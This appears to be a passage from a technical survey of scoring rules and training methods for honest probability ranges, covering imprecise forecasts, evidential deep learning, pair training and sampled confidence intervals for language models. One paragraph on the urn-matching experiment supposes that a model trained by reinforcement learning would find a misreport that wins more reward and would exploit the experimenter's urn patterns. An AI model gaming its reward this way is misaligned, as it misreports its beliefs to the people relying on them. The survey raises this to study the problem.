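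The result for E-admissibility is the strongest in this literature, because it recovers any set exactly and works with any strictly proper score. But it assumes we can find out which forecasts the forecaster finds acceptable, and the score gives the forecaster no reason to list them all. Suppose we ask the meteorologist for a list, draw one forecast from it at random and apply the Brier score. A list of 50% and 70% has an average penalty of 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it stays dry. A list containing only 60% has lower penalties in both cases, 0.16 and 0.36. Schervish and colleagues use the general form of this fact in their proof, where it lets them ignore randomised forecasts. As a training reward, the score therefore favours the shorter list. Letting the forecaster choose which item to score doesn't help either, because the other items then carry no penalty and the list can contain anything.

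### Drawing the weights after the report

Singh and colleagues include the person who will use the forecast in the scoring scheme. To act on a range, the user needs some way to weight the probabilities in it. The user tells the forecaster about the weights beforehand, acts on the report, and pays the forecaster a share of what the action turns out to be worth, perhaps with a fixed fee on top.

Announcing one fixed weighting isn't enough. If the user always acts on the midpoint, for example, ranges with the same midpoint earn the same payment, whatever their width. Singh and colleagues prove that the same kind of tie arises for every Pareto efficient rule, meaning one under which the user never overrules a preference that all the probabilities in the range support. Under such a rule, the payment can be strictly proper only for forecasters with a single probability.

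The user therefore announces only a distribution over weightings, and draws one after receiving the report. The theorem assumes that every weighting has some chance of being drawn, but a coin toss between the two ends of the range is enough to show how this works. The user acts on the lower end of the reported range if the coin lands heads, and the upper end if it lands tails. The payoff is 1 minus the Brier penalty of the number the user acts on, so higher is better.

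Take a forecaster whose range is 60 to 80%. Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster settles their own indecision with the same weights as the user. On heads, the forecaster therefore calculates with a 60% chance of rain, and on tails with an 80% chance. If the report runs from $a$ to $b$, the expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\left[1-0.24-(a-0.6)^2\right]+\tfrac12\left[1-0.16-(b-0.8)^2\right],$$

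which is highest at the honest report, where it equals 0.80. Any other report lowers at least one of the two terms. In a simulation of a forecaster with a range of 40 to 60%, where all weightings were equally likely, Singh and colleagues likewise found that only the honest range had the highest expected score. When they fixed the weights at one half each, "exactly 50%" did just as well.

The whole result depends on a strange assumption about the forecaster's indecision. The forecaster treats rain as less likely when the user's coin lands heads than when it lands tails, even though the coin has no influence on the weather. The next table adds two forecasters who hold the same range but don't let the coin affect their view of the weather. One always settles on 70%, and the other judges each report by its worst case.

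| Report | Forecaster adopts the weights drawn | Forecaster always uses 70% | Forecaster judges by the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80% (honest) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Exactly 70% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Exactly 60% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 50 to 90% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the forecaster who adopts the drawn weights does best by reporting the range. The others do best by reporting a single number, as does a forecaster who really has a single probability.

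We can also compare the payoffs in each kind of weather without considering the forecaster's beliefs. Averaged over the coin toss, "60 to 80%" pays 0.90 if it rains and 0.50 if it stays dry, while "exactly 70%" pays 0.91 and 0.51, so the single number pays more in either case. Every range pays less than its midpoint in the same way, because acting on a randomly chosen end adds a quarter of the squared width to the average penalty. The random draw therefore doesn't remove the obstacle that the earlier theorems describe, and the forecaster overlooks it by letting their view of the weather depend on the coin.

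This could be reasonable in some situations. Singh and colleagues suggest reading a range as the joint report of several forecasters who disagree. An adviser who thinks the user should settle that disagreement might accept whichever weights the user draws. But a training algorithm averages the reward over the coin tosses and the outcomes, and that average is higher for a single number. A developer could run the scheme, since it gives each report one score, but training on it would remove the ranges. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications of their score to future work.

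### Making honest ranges permissible

Konek (2023) weakens the requirement in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*. He requires only that the honest range be admissible, meaning that no other report is sure to do better, and not that it be the unique best report. He describes a belief by the gambles that someone who held it would accept. That person can err by accepting a gamble that loses or by passing up one that would have won. The penalty adds up both kinds of error over all gambles, with larger losses and larger missed gains counting for more.

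A simplified version for one event shows how this treats ranges. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, which a forecaster can buy or sell at any price from 0 to 1. Someone whose range runs from $p$ to $q$ buys at prices below $p$, sells at prices above $q$, and does neither in between. Suppose each unit lost counts $k$ times as much as each unit of missed gain. Adding up the errors over all prices gives, apart from a constant factor, these penalties:

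$$\text{rain: } k(1-q)^2+(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{dry: } kp^2+q^2.$$

If $k$ is 1, the penalty is the Brier penalty for $p$ plus the Brier penalty for $q$. Both are smallest on average at the same number, so reporting a range never does better on average than reporting that number. This agrees with one of Konek's general results, that the score is strictly proper for single probabilities if the penalty for a gamble is proportional to what it wins or loses, with the same factor for both kinds of error.

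If losses count $k$ times as much as missed gains, with $k>1$, a range becomes worthwhile because it avoids some losing trades. If a forecaster is certain that the chance of rain is exactly 50% and $k=2$, the best report is a range from one third to two thirds, which has an expected penalty of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for "exactly 50%". In general, the odds at the lower end of the best range are the odds the forecaster believes in divided by $k$, and the odds at the upper end are those odds multiplied by $k$.

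So the developer's choice of $k$ sets the width of the range, as the penalty for width did in the modified Brier score. With $k=2$, a range is admissible only if the odds at its upper end are four times the odds at its lower end, apart from the extreme reports of 0 and 100%. The meteorologist's range of 50 to 70% isn't admissible with $k=2$. It is with $k$ at about 1.53, but then it is also the best report for a colleague who is certain that the chance of rain is 60.4%.

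Konek's goal allows for this, because he asks only that each consistent belief be admissible under some score, not that one score permit them all. His most general construction, which he calls "lamentably baroque", covers three possible outcomes. It starts from a given set of probabilities and builds a score under which, he proves, that set is admissible. The claim that the score also rules out all inconsistent beliefs rests on two conjectures he hasn't proved. The construction can't be used to learn an unknown range, because the score has to be built from that range.

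Seidenfeld and colleagues also have a standard for ranges that tests consistency rather than honesty. They use the Brier-style penalty that always favours the forecaster, with nothing added for width, but compare a report only with rivals that are at least as precise. Suppose someone gives 10 to 35% to each of three possible outcomes. These ranges are needlessly wide, because if two outcomes have at most 35% each, the third must have at least 30%. Their total penalty is 0.44 whichever outcome occurs, while equally wide ranges of 25 to 50% have a total penalty of 0.375. The first report is therefore inconsistent by this standard. But the standard accepts both 25 to 50% and 30 to 40% for each outcome, so it can't be used to determine which of these a forecaster honestly holds.

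Part of Konek's reply to the impossibility theorems is that training a neural network with standard software requires a single-number penalty that changes smoothly with the report, so a scheme with strict priorities is little help. He also argues that a score that gives forecasters a reason to shade their reports isn't always bad. A forecaster who is too afraid of making false claims may give ranges that are too wide to be useful, and a score could push that forecaster towards narrower ones. Public health officials, by contrast, might prefer experts to report as though they feared losses more than they do.

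This is a fair point about what a user may want, and the penalty above would work in training software, but how cautious the ranges look would then depend on the reward. A model trained with $k=2$ would give wide ranges even on questions where it had learned the exact frequency from outcomes, and a reader would easily mistake their width for a lack of evidence.

Konek's opening example of a score for imprecise forecasts is the interval score, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used to compare research teams. The example could also mislead, because the Hub's intervals were prediction intervals for numbers of cases and deaths. The score's success there is no evidence that a similar one could work for ranges of probabilities.

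### When good scores and calibration separate

For single probabilities, a strictly proper score and a calibration check both favour moving the stated figure towards the observed frequency. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) studied whether the same is true of ranges when the user acts on the worst case. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of that work, the goals of scoring well and being calibrated can diverge, and the resulting score is proper but not strictly proper.

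*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes a simple definition of calibration for ranges. A set of forecasts is calibrated if the number of events that occurred lies between the sum of the forecasts' lower ends and the sum of their upper ends. For example, if the forecast on each of ten days is a 50 to 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on five, six or seven of those days.

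Suppose that it rains on 35 days out of 100, and that the user picks the action with the best worst case under the reported range, and the forecaster receives the Brier penalty of that action. The following forecasters each give the same report every day:

| Daily report | Calibrated? | Number the user acts on | Average penalty (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 70% | Yes | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0 to 100% | Yes | 50% | 0.25 |
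| Exactly 50% | No | 50% | 0.25 |
| Exactly 40% | No | 40% | 0.23 |
| Exactly 35% | Yes | 35% | 0.2275 |

The first three reports have the same penalty, though one of them fails the check. "Exactly 40%" also fails, but it has a lower penalty than the two ranges that pass. The score measures how useful a report is to a cautious user, and a calibrated range can be less useful to that user than a slightly wrong number.

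A developer can compute this penalty and train on it, since it is a single number. But the penalty changes only if the report changes the user's action. When a range contains 50%, its width doesn't affect the penalty, so training wouldn't teach a model whether to say 30 to 70% or 0 to 100%. Adding a calibration check wouldn't teach it this either, because both ranges can pass.

### Matching an event to a partly known urn

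Economists have long measured beliefs by offering people choices between bets. In the usual method, someone can bet either on an event or on drawing a red ball from an urn whose contents they know. The experimenter varies the share of red balls until the person has no preference between the two bets. If the person has a single probability for the event, it equals that share.

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, explain why this fails for ranges. Under the Hurwicz rule, the matching share is a weighted average of the two ends of the range, and the weight depends on how much the person dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the matching share is 66% for a bet on the event and 26% for a bet against it. These answers could come from someone with a range of 50 to 90% who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, or from someone with a range of 65 to 75% and a weight of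 0.9.

Their solution is to make the urn uncertain too. They tell the person that at least a certain number of the 100 balls are red and at least a certain number are blue, and say nothing about the rest. For the meteorologist, the matching urn has at least 50 red balls and at least 30 blue ones, so the chance of drawing red is somewhere from 50 to 70%, the same range as for rain. To find the match, we look for an urn that leaves the person indifferent between betting on rain and betting on red, and also between betting against rain and betting on blue. The person's attitude to uncertainty affects both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels out. Under the Hurwicz rule, only one urn fits unless the weight on the worst case is exactly one half.

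The method drops the assumption that a formula can compute the reward from the report and the outcome alone. It instead needs a second source of uncertainty, and a person who has the same attitude to uncertainty about the balls as to uncertainty about the weather.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried it in three experiments with 233 students. In one, 101 people in Paris bet on chips drawn from opaque bags, each holding 100 green and yellow chips. They knew only how many green chips had come up in 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, with each chip put back after it was drawn. For each bag, they made a series of choices between bets on the next chip and bets on urns, and could then correct the result with a two-handled slider. Everyone received €10, plus €20 if they won a bet that the computer picked from their choices. For other bags, the same people stated a range, with no reward for accuracy.

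| Earlier draws | Share of green | Median width, from choices | Median width, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The ranges inferred from choices narrowed as the evidence grew. At a 50% share of green, 49 of 51 people had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100, and at 25% it was 45 of 50. The stated ranges changed much less, and after 100 draws they were clearly too wide by comparison. About 80% of the ranges from choices contained the probability you get by starting with all mixtures equally likely and updating on the draws. This suggests the ranges were in roughly the right place, although a range 0.64 wide would be very likely to contain that probability anyway.

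The other experiments used winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, and marks in two entrance exams that the participants had taken. Participants gave wider ranges for the exam with the less predictable marking (a median average width of 0.14, against 0.09 for the mathematics exam). They also tended to give wider ranges for Sydney than for Paris, but that difference could have been due to chance.

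This is the best evidence that real rewards can get people to report honest probability ranges, but it depends on participants not reasoning strategically about the payment. The reported range determines which urns the computer may offer, so a strategic participant can misreport to get better urns. Suppose someone has a range of 30 to 70%, puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case (the median weight in the Paris temperature experiment), and averages over the possible draws. Reporting honestly is worth as much to them as a 47% chance of the prize. Reporting "0 to 100%" is worth as much as a 60% chance, because the computer then always gives them a bet on an urn with no guaranteed balls of the losing colour.

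Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that under the Hurwicz rule a strategic reporter would always answer "exactly 0%", "exactly 100%" or "0 to 100%", whatever their belief. None of the students in the experiments did so for every event, and only one did so for more than half. The slider also hid the advantage of misreporting, because it showed one choice at a time. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so a model trained on many rounds of this game could well find the misreport that the students overlooked. It would also learn how the experimenter usually fills the urns, which would give it information about the balls that were meant to be unknown.

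Abdellaoui and colleagues object to the shortcut of treating the chance of rain as an unknown quantity and asking for a prediction interval for it. They argue that the scores for such intervals assume the reporter has a precise distribution over the possible chances, which a person with a probability range lacks. The interval also couldn't be checked, because nobody observes the chance of rain.

### The schemes compared

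| Scheme | Assumption dropped | What the reporter must be like | Usable as a training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalties in strict priority (Seidenfeld and colleagues) | The score is one number | Judges by the worst case, possibly after discarding reports that aren't E-admissible | No. Adding the penalties rewards false precision, and training each end separately leads both to the same frequency |
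| Every acceptable forecast (Schervish and colleagues) | The forecaster makes one report | Uses E-admissibility and lists all acceptable forecasts without being paid to | No. A shorter list scores better |
| Weights drawn after the report (Singh and colleagues) | The reward depends only on the report and the outcome | Adopts whichever weights the user draws | It gives one number, but the average favours a single probability |
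| Scores that permit ranges (Konek) | The honest range is the unique best report | Content with a report that no other is sure to beat | Yes in simple cases, but the developer's settings determine the width |
| Worst-case score (Fröhlich and Williamson) | The honest range is the unique best report | Judges by the worst case, as the user does | It gives one number, but many ranges tie |
| Matching urns (Abdellaoui and colleagues) | A formula scores the report against the outcome | Treats both kinds of uncertainty alike and doesn't exploit the payment scheme | No. Misreporting can win more |

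## Does learning from outcomes teach a model a range of probabilities at all?

The meteorologist in the impossibility theorems already has a range of 50 to 70%, and the difficulty is rewarding an honest report of it. Schemes that try to get round the theorems also assume an existing range or get the imprecision from elsewhere. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024), for example, gets it by tying scores to a data model and a decision problem. A model that learns from outcomes doesn't start with a range, and rewarding its reports won't give it one if each question has only one outcome.

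### One outcome per question

Consider all the training questions that a model can't tell apart, such as all days with the same weather readings. The model gives the same report $r$ on each of them. If it rains on a share $f$ of those days, and the reward is $S(r,1)$ for rain and $S(r,0)$ for dry weather, the average reward is

$$f\,S(r,1) + (1-f)\,S(r,0).$$

Whether the report is a number, a range, a whole distribution or a paragraph of text, its average reward depends on the days only through $f$.

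So the amount of evidence doesn't change which report earns the most reward. If it rains on 7 days out of 10, the total reward is $7S(r,1)+3S(r,0)$. If it rains on 7,000 days out of 10,000, every report's total is multiplied by a thousand, so the same report comes out best, even though 10,000 days are much stronger evidence than 10 that the chance of rain is 70%.

The reward doesn't depend on the chances behind the frequency either. Rain might have had a 70% chance on each of those days, or it might have been certain on 70% of them and impossible on the others, for reasons that the readings don't show. We might want the model to report "exactly 70%" in the first case and a wide range in the second, but the reward can't favour giving different answers in the two cases.

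A real network may still behave differently after ten cases than after ten thousand, because of its starting parameters or what it learned from other questions. It might also learn that frequencies based on few cases tend to be too extreme, and move its estimate towards 50%. But this only changes which single number the reward favours, and the model still isn't rewarded for the width of a range.

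### Scoring a distribution over probabilities

Machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of what the chances are. A model can express epistemic uncertainty by outputting a distribution over probabilities, for instance with half the weight on 50% and half on 70%. Unlike the meteorologist's range, this report has weights, but we can convert it to a range by taking the middle 90% of the distribution. A second-order loss is a penalty that compares the reported distribution with an outcome, and a lower loss is better.

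Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any second-order loss rewards honesty. They calculate the expected penalty by averaging over the probabilities in the forecaster's belief $Q$ and then over the outcomes. For a report $R$ about rain, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\bigl[p\,L(R,1)+(1-p)\,L(R,0)\bigr] = m\,L(R,1)+(1-m)\,L(R,0),$$

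where $m$ is the mean of $Q$. Someone who is sure that the chance is 60% and someone evenly split between 50% and 70% have the same mean, so they expect the same penalty from every report. A strictly proper loss would need a different best report for each of them, so no such loss exists.

Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that under certain conditions no second-order loss is even proper, but it goes too far as stated. One set of conditions requires the loss to be almost continuous, and to be lower exactly when the report gives a higher average probability to what happened. The Brier penalty of the reported mean meets those conditions, and it is proper, because an honest report always has the right mean. But every other report with that mean scores the same as the honest one, so the loss still can't elicit any doubt. They are still right about the underlying problem, which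 is that the report is about probabilities while the feedback consists only of outcomes.

### What evidential deep learning learns

Evidential deep learning trains networks with second-order losses anyway. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty, describes the usual set-up. For each of $K$ possible answers, the network outputs a number $\alpha_k$ of at least 1. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted probability of an answer is its $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all $K$ outputs, and the measure of doubt is $K$ divided by that sum. On a yes-or-no question, outputs of 7 for yes and 3 for no give yes a probability of 70% with a doubt of 0.2, while outputs of 700 and 300 give the same probability with a doubt of 0.002.

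The main part of the loss is the Brier penalty averaged over this distribution. If the distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, the average is

$$(m-y)^2 + v.$$

Spreading the distribution out adds $v$ to the penalty whatever the outcome, so the best report puts all its weight on one probability. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves this for a broad class of losses that includes the Brier and logarithmic penalties. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best report expresses complete certainty that the coin's chance of heads is 70%.

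To prevent this collapse, developers add a regulariser, here a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Bengs and colleagues show that if $\lambda$ is too small, the best report is still certain on little data, and if it is too large, doubt remains even with unlimited data. Their bounds don't cover the values of $\lambda$ in between, but for the logarithmic penalty we can work out the best report exactly. It matches the belief of a Bayesian who started with a uniform distribution and then saw $1/\lambda$ cases with the observed frequency. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the network should always report as much doubt as 100 cases would leave, however many there really were.

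| Outcomes in training | Bayesian's 90% range for the chance | Best report, $\lambda=0.1$ | Best report, $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 44 to 86% | 44 to 86% | 62 to 77% |
| 70 of 100 | 62 to 77% | 44 to 86% | 62 to 77% |
| 7,000 of 10,000 | 69.2 to 70.8% | 44 to 86% | 62 to 77% |

A developer could lower $\lambda$ as the data grow, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the developer would then be controlling the model's uncertainty from outside. This would also be hard to do well, because the same network may have seen ten cases similar to one question and ten thousand similar to another. In practice, $\lambda$ varies widely, and *probly* ends training with it at 1 on one image dataset and 0.01 on another.

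The regulariser looks better in the simulation by Bengs and colleagues, because its results fit a penalty applied once to the whole sample rather than once per example. The penalty then acts like an ordinary Bayesian prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Even so, the model was as uncertain about a fair coin after 100,000 tosses with $\lambda=10$ as after 1,000 tosses with $\lambda=0.1$.

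In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared what such networks learn in practice with the spread of predictions an ordinary network gives when retrained on fresh samples of the same size. They don't call this spread the true uncertainty, but it is a reasonable standard for a method meant to show how far limited data can mislead it.

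Their simulated task had yes-or-no outcomes with a true probability that varied smoothly between 50% and 90%. For comparison, they retrained the ordinary network on 100 samples. Without a regulariser, the evidential network was almost certain of its probabilities. With one, its ranges were wider but still far from that comparison, especially for inputs outside the training data. Values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 made little difference to this.

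Some evidential methods score only the mean of the reported distribution. This avoids the collapse, but it gives all distributions with the same mean the same score. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the outputs that determine its reported uncertainty varied widely between runs. Adding a regulariser made the runs more alike, as we would expect if the regulariser, not the data, determined which of the equally scored distributions the network reported.

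Evidential networks get good results at tasks such as spotting inputs unlike the training data, which their defenders can cite as support. Jürgens and colleagues reply that these tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, similarly conclude that the networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest also accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which helps but takes more computation.

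Some recent work accepts the criticism and aims for less. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats evidential learning as a heuristic and combines a regulariser with early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing. This may produce a useful warning signal, but the choice of when to stop also affects the width. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing a lack of knowledge. Such an objective can build in sensible doubt, but if it averages a penalty over single outcomes, the outcomes still contribute only their frequency.

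*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a way to test a model's reported doubt against single outcomes, called epistemic calibration. Among all questions that receive the same distribution over probabilities, the frequency of "yes" must equal that distribution's mean. This can expose a model whose average predictions are wrong when it reports a lot of doubt. But the paper also proves that, for a model that passes, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. A model could pass with invented widths, for example by taking the days on which it rains 70% of the time and reporting "exactly 70%" on a random half and "50 to 90%" on the rest.

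### Two outcomes for the same question

Suppose we have two boxes of coins that look identical. In the first box, every coin is fair. In the second, half always land heads and half always land tails. If we toss each coin once, both boxes give about 50% heads, and we can't tell them apart no matter how many coins we toss. If we toss each coin twice, the two results agree half the time in the first box and every time in the second.

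More generally, let $\theta$ be a coin's chance of heads, and suppose it varies from coin to coin with mean $m$. The chance of two heads from the same coin is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

so the frequency of double heads shows how much the chances vary. With a mean of 70%, it is 49% if every coin has a 70% chance, 53% if half have 50% and half have 90%, and 70% if every coin always lands the same way. An ordinary strictly proper score for the pair of results now has a different best report in each case.

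Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They train a model with the logarithmic penalty to predict two independent answers to each question, and let it see the first answer before predicting the second. A model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from this peek. A model that is lumping different questions together does gain, and how much its prediction changes gives a measure of its ignorance. If $p(a)$ is its probability for answer $a$, and $p(a \mid a)$ is its probability for $a$ after seeing that the first answer was $a$, the estimated variance of the true probability is

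$$V = p(a)\,\bigl(p(a \mid a) - p(a)\bigr).$$

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the others. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, this variance matches how much the true probabilities vary among the questions the model can't tell apart.

The variance gives a probability range. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the true probability differs from the model's figure by more than $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of questions. If the figure is 50% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, at least 95% of the coins have a chance of heads between about 41% and 59%. The guarantee covers the questions as a group, not each coin. The range is often wider than necessary because it has to hold for any distribution with that variance.

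This guarantee assumes a calibrated model. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues' method doesn't need that assumption if there is a held-out set of paired outcomes. Suppose the model assigns probability $p$, the true probability is $\theta$, and the two outcomes are $y_1$ and $y_2$. Because the outcomes are independent, the product $(y_1-p)(y_2-p)$ equals $(\theta-p)^2$ on average. A developer can therefore estimate the model's average squared error without observing $\theta$, and widen its ranges to match. Johnson and colleagues illustrated the method with a million held-out pairs, so precise ranges may need a lot of data.

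They tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that more than 50 people each had labelled. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each of ten labels. The competing methods received the same two labels per image, but as separate examples. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. An honest method's reported variance should match its actual squared error:

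| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair training (better of two networks) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The evidential network predicted the labels badly, which accounts for much of its gap. The ensemble is a more informative comparison because it was as accurate as the pair-trained network. Its reported variance stayed at 0.014 even when its actual error nearly tripled.

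Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "that's an even number". They measured the model's confidence in a statement by dividing the statement's probability by its probability after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, "Sure, that's six" became four times as likely once the model had seen it as a first answer, so the confidence was 0.25. In theory, the share of false statements should be no more than 1 minus the confidence, and this mostly held across 3,000 digits. In rare cases, malformed statements got absurd confidence values of 10,000 or more. The test is a good sign that pair training can work on text, but it is little evidence of how well it would work for a large model answering varied questions.

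### More than two outcomes

Pairs of outcomes reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the rest of their distribution. Suppose half the coins in one box have a 50% chance of heads and half have a 90% chance. In a second box, 80% of the coins have an 80% chance of heads and the rest have a 30% chance. If you draw a coin at random from either box, it has a 70% chance of landing heads on one toss and a 53% chance of landing heads on both of two tosses. Three tosses per coin would distinguish the boxes, but the difference is small, since all three land heads 42.7% of the time in the first box and 41.5% in the second.

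*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. A model that reports a distribution over probabilities is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities follow that distribution among the questions that receive the same report. The paper's example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. All such scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which are which. A higher-order calibrated model would put all its weight on 50% in the first case and split it evenly between 0% and 100% in the second.

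We can read honest ranges off such a model. If a range contains 90% of the reported distribution, it also contains the true probability for 90% of the questions for which the model reports that distribution. Prediction intervals have the same coverage property, but here the unknown quantity is the true probability.

The guarantee weakens when the match is only approximate. Having only $k$ answers per yes-or-no question can add an error of up to $1/\sqrt{k}$, on a scale where chances of 50% and 60% are 0.2 apart. If the total error is 0.01, widening a 95% range by 5 percentage points at each end guarantees 85% coverage. But by this bound, getting the error down to 0.01 would take 10,000 answers per question. The bound covers the worst case, and a few answers are enough for some purposes. For example, two are enough to estimate how much of the expected Brier penalty comes from chance and how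 much from the model's ignorance.

Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H. They first trained an ordinary network on single labels, then grouped images with similar predictions and used the repeated labels to learn the distribution within each group. Their estimates of how much people disagree about an image improved with more labels per image, and clearly kept improving beyond two. When the model's doubt about an image was mostly ignorance, the image tended to show an object from an odd angle or closely cropped, and people found it easy. The images with the most real disagreement were mostly blurry or ambiguous, though one was a seemingly clear picture of a cat in someone's arms.

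Using repeated outcomes doesn't make the reward depend on the number of training questions. If ten coins and ten thousand coins produce the same frequencies of pairs, the same report is best for both. Pair training can reward doubt about a small sample if the question includes that sample. Suppose the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model sees each coin's earlier tosses. After 7 heads in 10, the next two tosses are both heads 46.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% if all coins with that record had the same chance. After 7,000 heads in 10,000, the difference almost disappears. The best report therefore has a wider spread for the short record than for the long one.

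### Which questions have repeated outcomes?

Repeated outcomes are easy to get when the outcome is a person's judgment, because a developer can ask several people to label the same image or several doctors to read the same scan. They are even easier to get from a simulator, or from another model that the developer wants to imitate, because either can produce as many answers as needed. A developer can also sample many of a language model's answers to the same maths problem and mark each one. Doing this for a set of problems distinguishes a model that has a 70% chance of solving each problem from one that always solves 70% of them and never solves the rest.

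The repeats have to be independent, and they have to measure what the model is predicting. If two doctors discuss a scan before answering, their agreement will look like something the model should have known. Even independent opinions show only how doctors judge the scan, not how the patient will fare, and as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a health outcome happens only once per patient.

We can check a settled fact twice, such as who won an election in 1950, but the two outcomes will always agree. If a model is right about such facts 70% of the time when it says 70%, the variance is always 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so pairs of outcomes add no information beyond the single probability.

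Tomorrow's rain, the next election and a patient's recovery each happen once. Pairing similar events, such as two days with the same readings, gives the wrong answer. If we draw two different coins from the box where every coin always lands the same way, their tosses agree half the time, just as they would if all the coins were fair. A model trained on such pairs would learn to report no doubt about the chance, however much the chances varied. For one-off events, the width of a range has to come from assumptions, such as a Bayesian prior, or from a calculation on the trained model that uses more than the outcomes.

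## Can an honest range be computed from a model trained to give single predictions?

A developer can reward only single predictions, for which strictly proper scores exist, and then use a separate procedure to compute a range from the finished model. Because the range doesn't affect the reward, training gives the model no reason to make it wider or narrower. This approach is an alternative to the interval score for ranges of quantities, and one of the few options for ranges of probabilities, where no ordinary score works.

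The procedure can use the spread of the model's answers to a repeated question, disagreement among several models, the size of the model's past errors, or the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer (the units of text it writes one at a time).

### Asking the same question many times

Suppose we ask a language model for a city's population 100 times, in separate conversations. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. We sort them, drop the five lowest and the five highest, and report the range of the rest as a 90% interval. A 99% interval needs more than 100 answers, because dropping 0.5% at each end would mean dropping half an answer.

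In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why the spread might be honest. They studied base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token of existing text, using the logarithmic score. They repeatedly sampled answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, these shares were well calibrated when the models answered directly.

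Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily improve its score. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agree. It could improve its score by making the majority answer slightly less likely in all such cases. Training should produce that change, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only parts of this argument, but they used it to correctly predict two failures. Models were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and so were models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions.

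The second failure is more serious for this workaround, since most models people use have had such training. A right-or-wrong reward pushes all the probability onto the most likely answer, so the model's answers agree more than the evidence warrants. Even without such a reward, agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. On the questions where a Qwen model's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For a Llama model, the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

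The spread also depends on the temperature, which the developer sets to control how random the sampling is. Raising it widens every interval. Epstein and colleagues describe choosing the temperature that gives the right coverage on questions with known answers, but they didn't try it because it would take too much sampling.

Sampling may not always be necessary. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B number series to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then used the pinball loss to train a probe to predict seven quantiles of those answers from the model's internal activations. The loss compared the probe's output with the model's answers rather than the true values, so the probe minimized it by giving the quantiles of the model's distribution, even if that distribution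 was inaccurate. Before the model had written any digits, the probe could recover the spread well, though it was less well calibrated on data unlike its training series.

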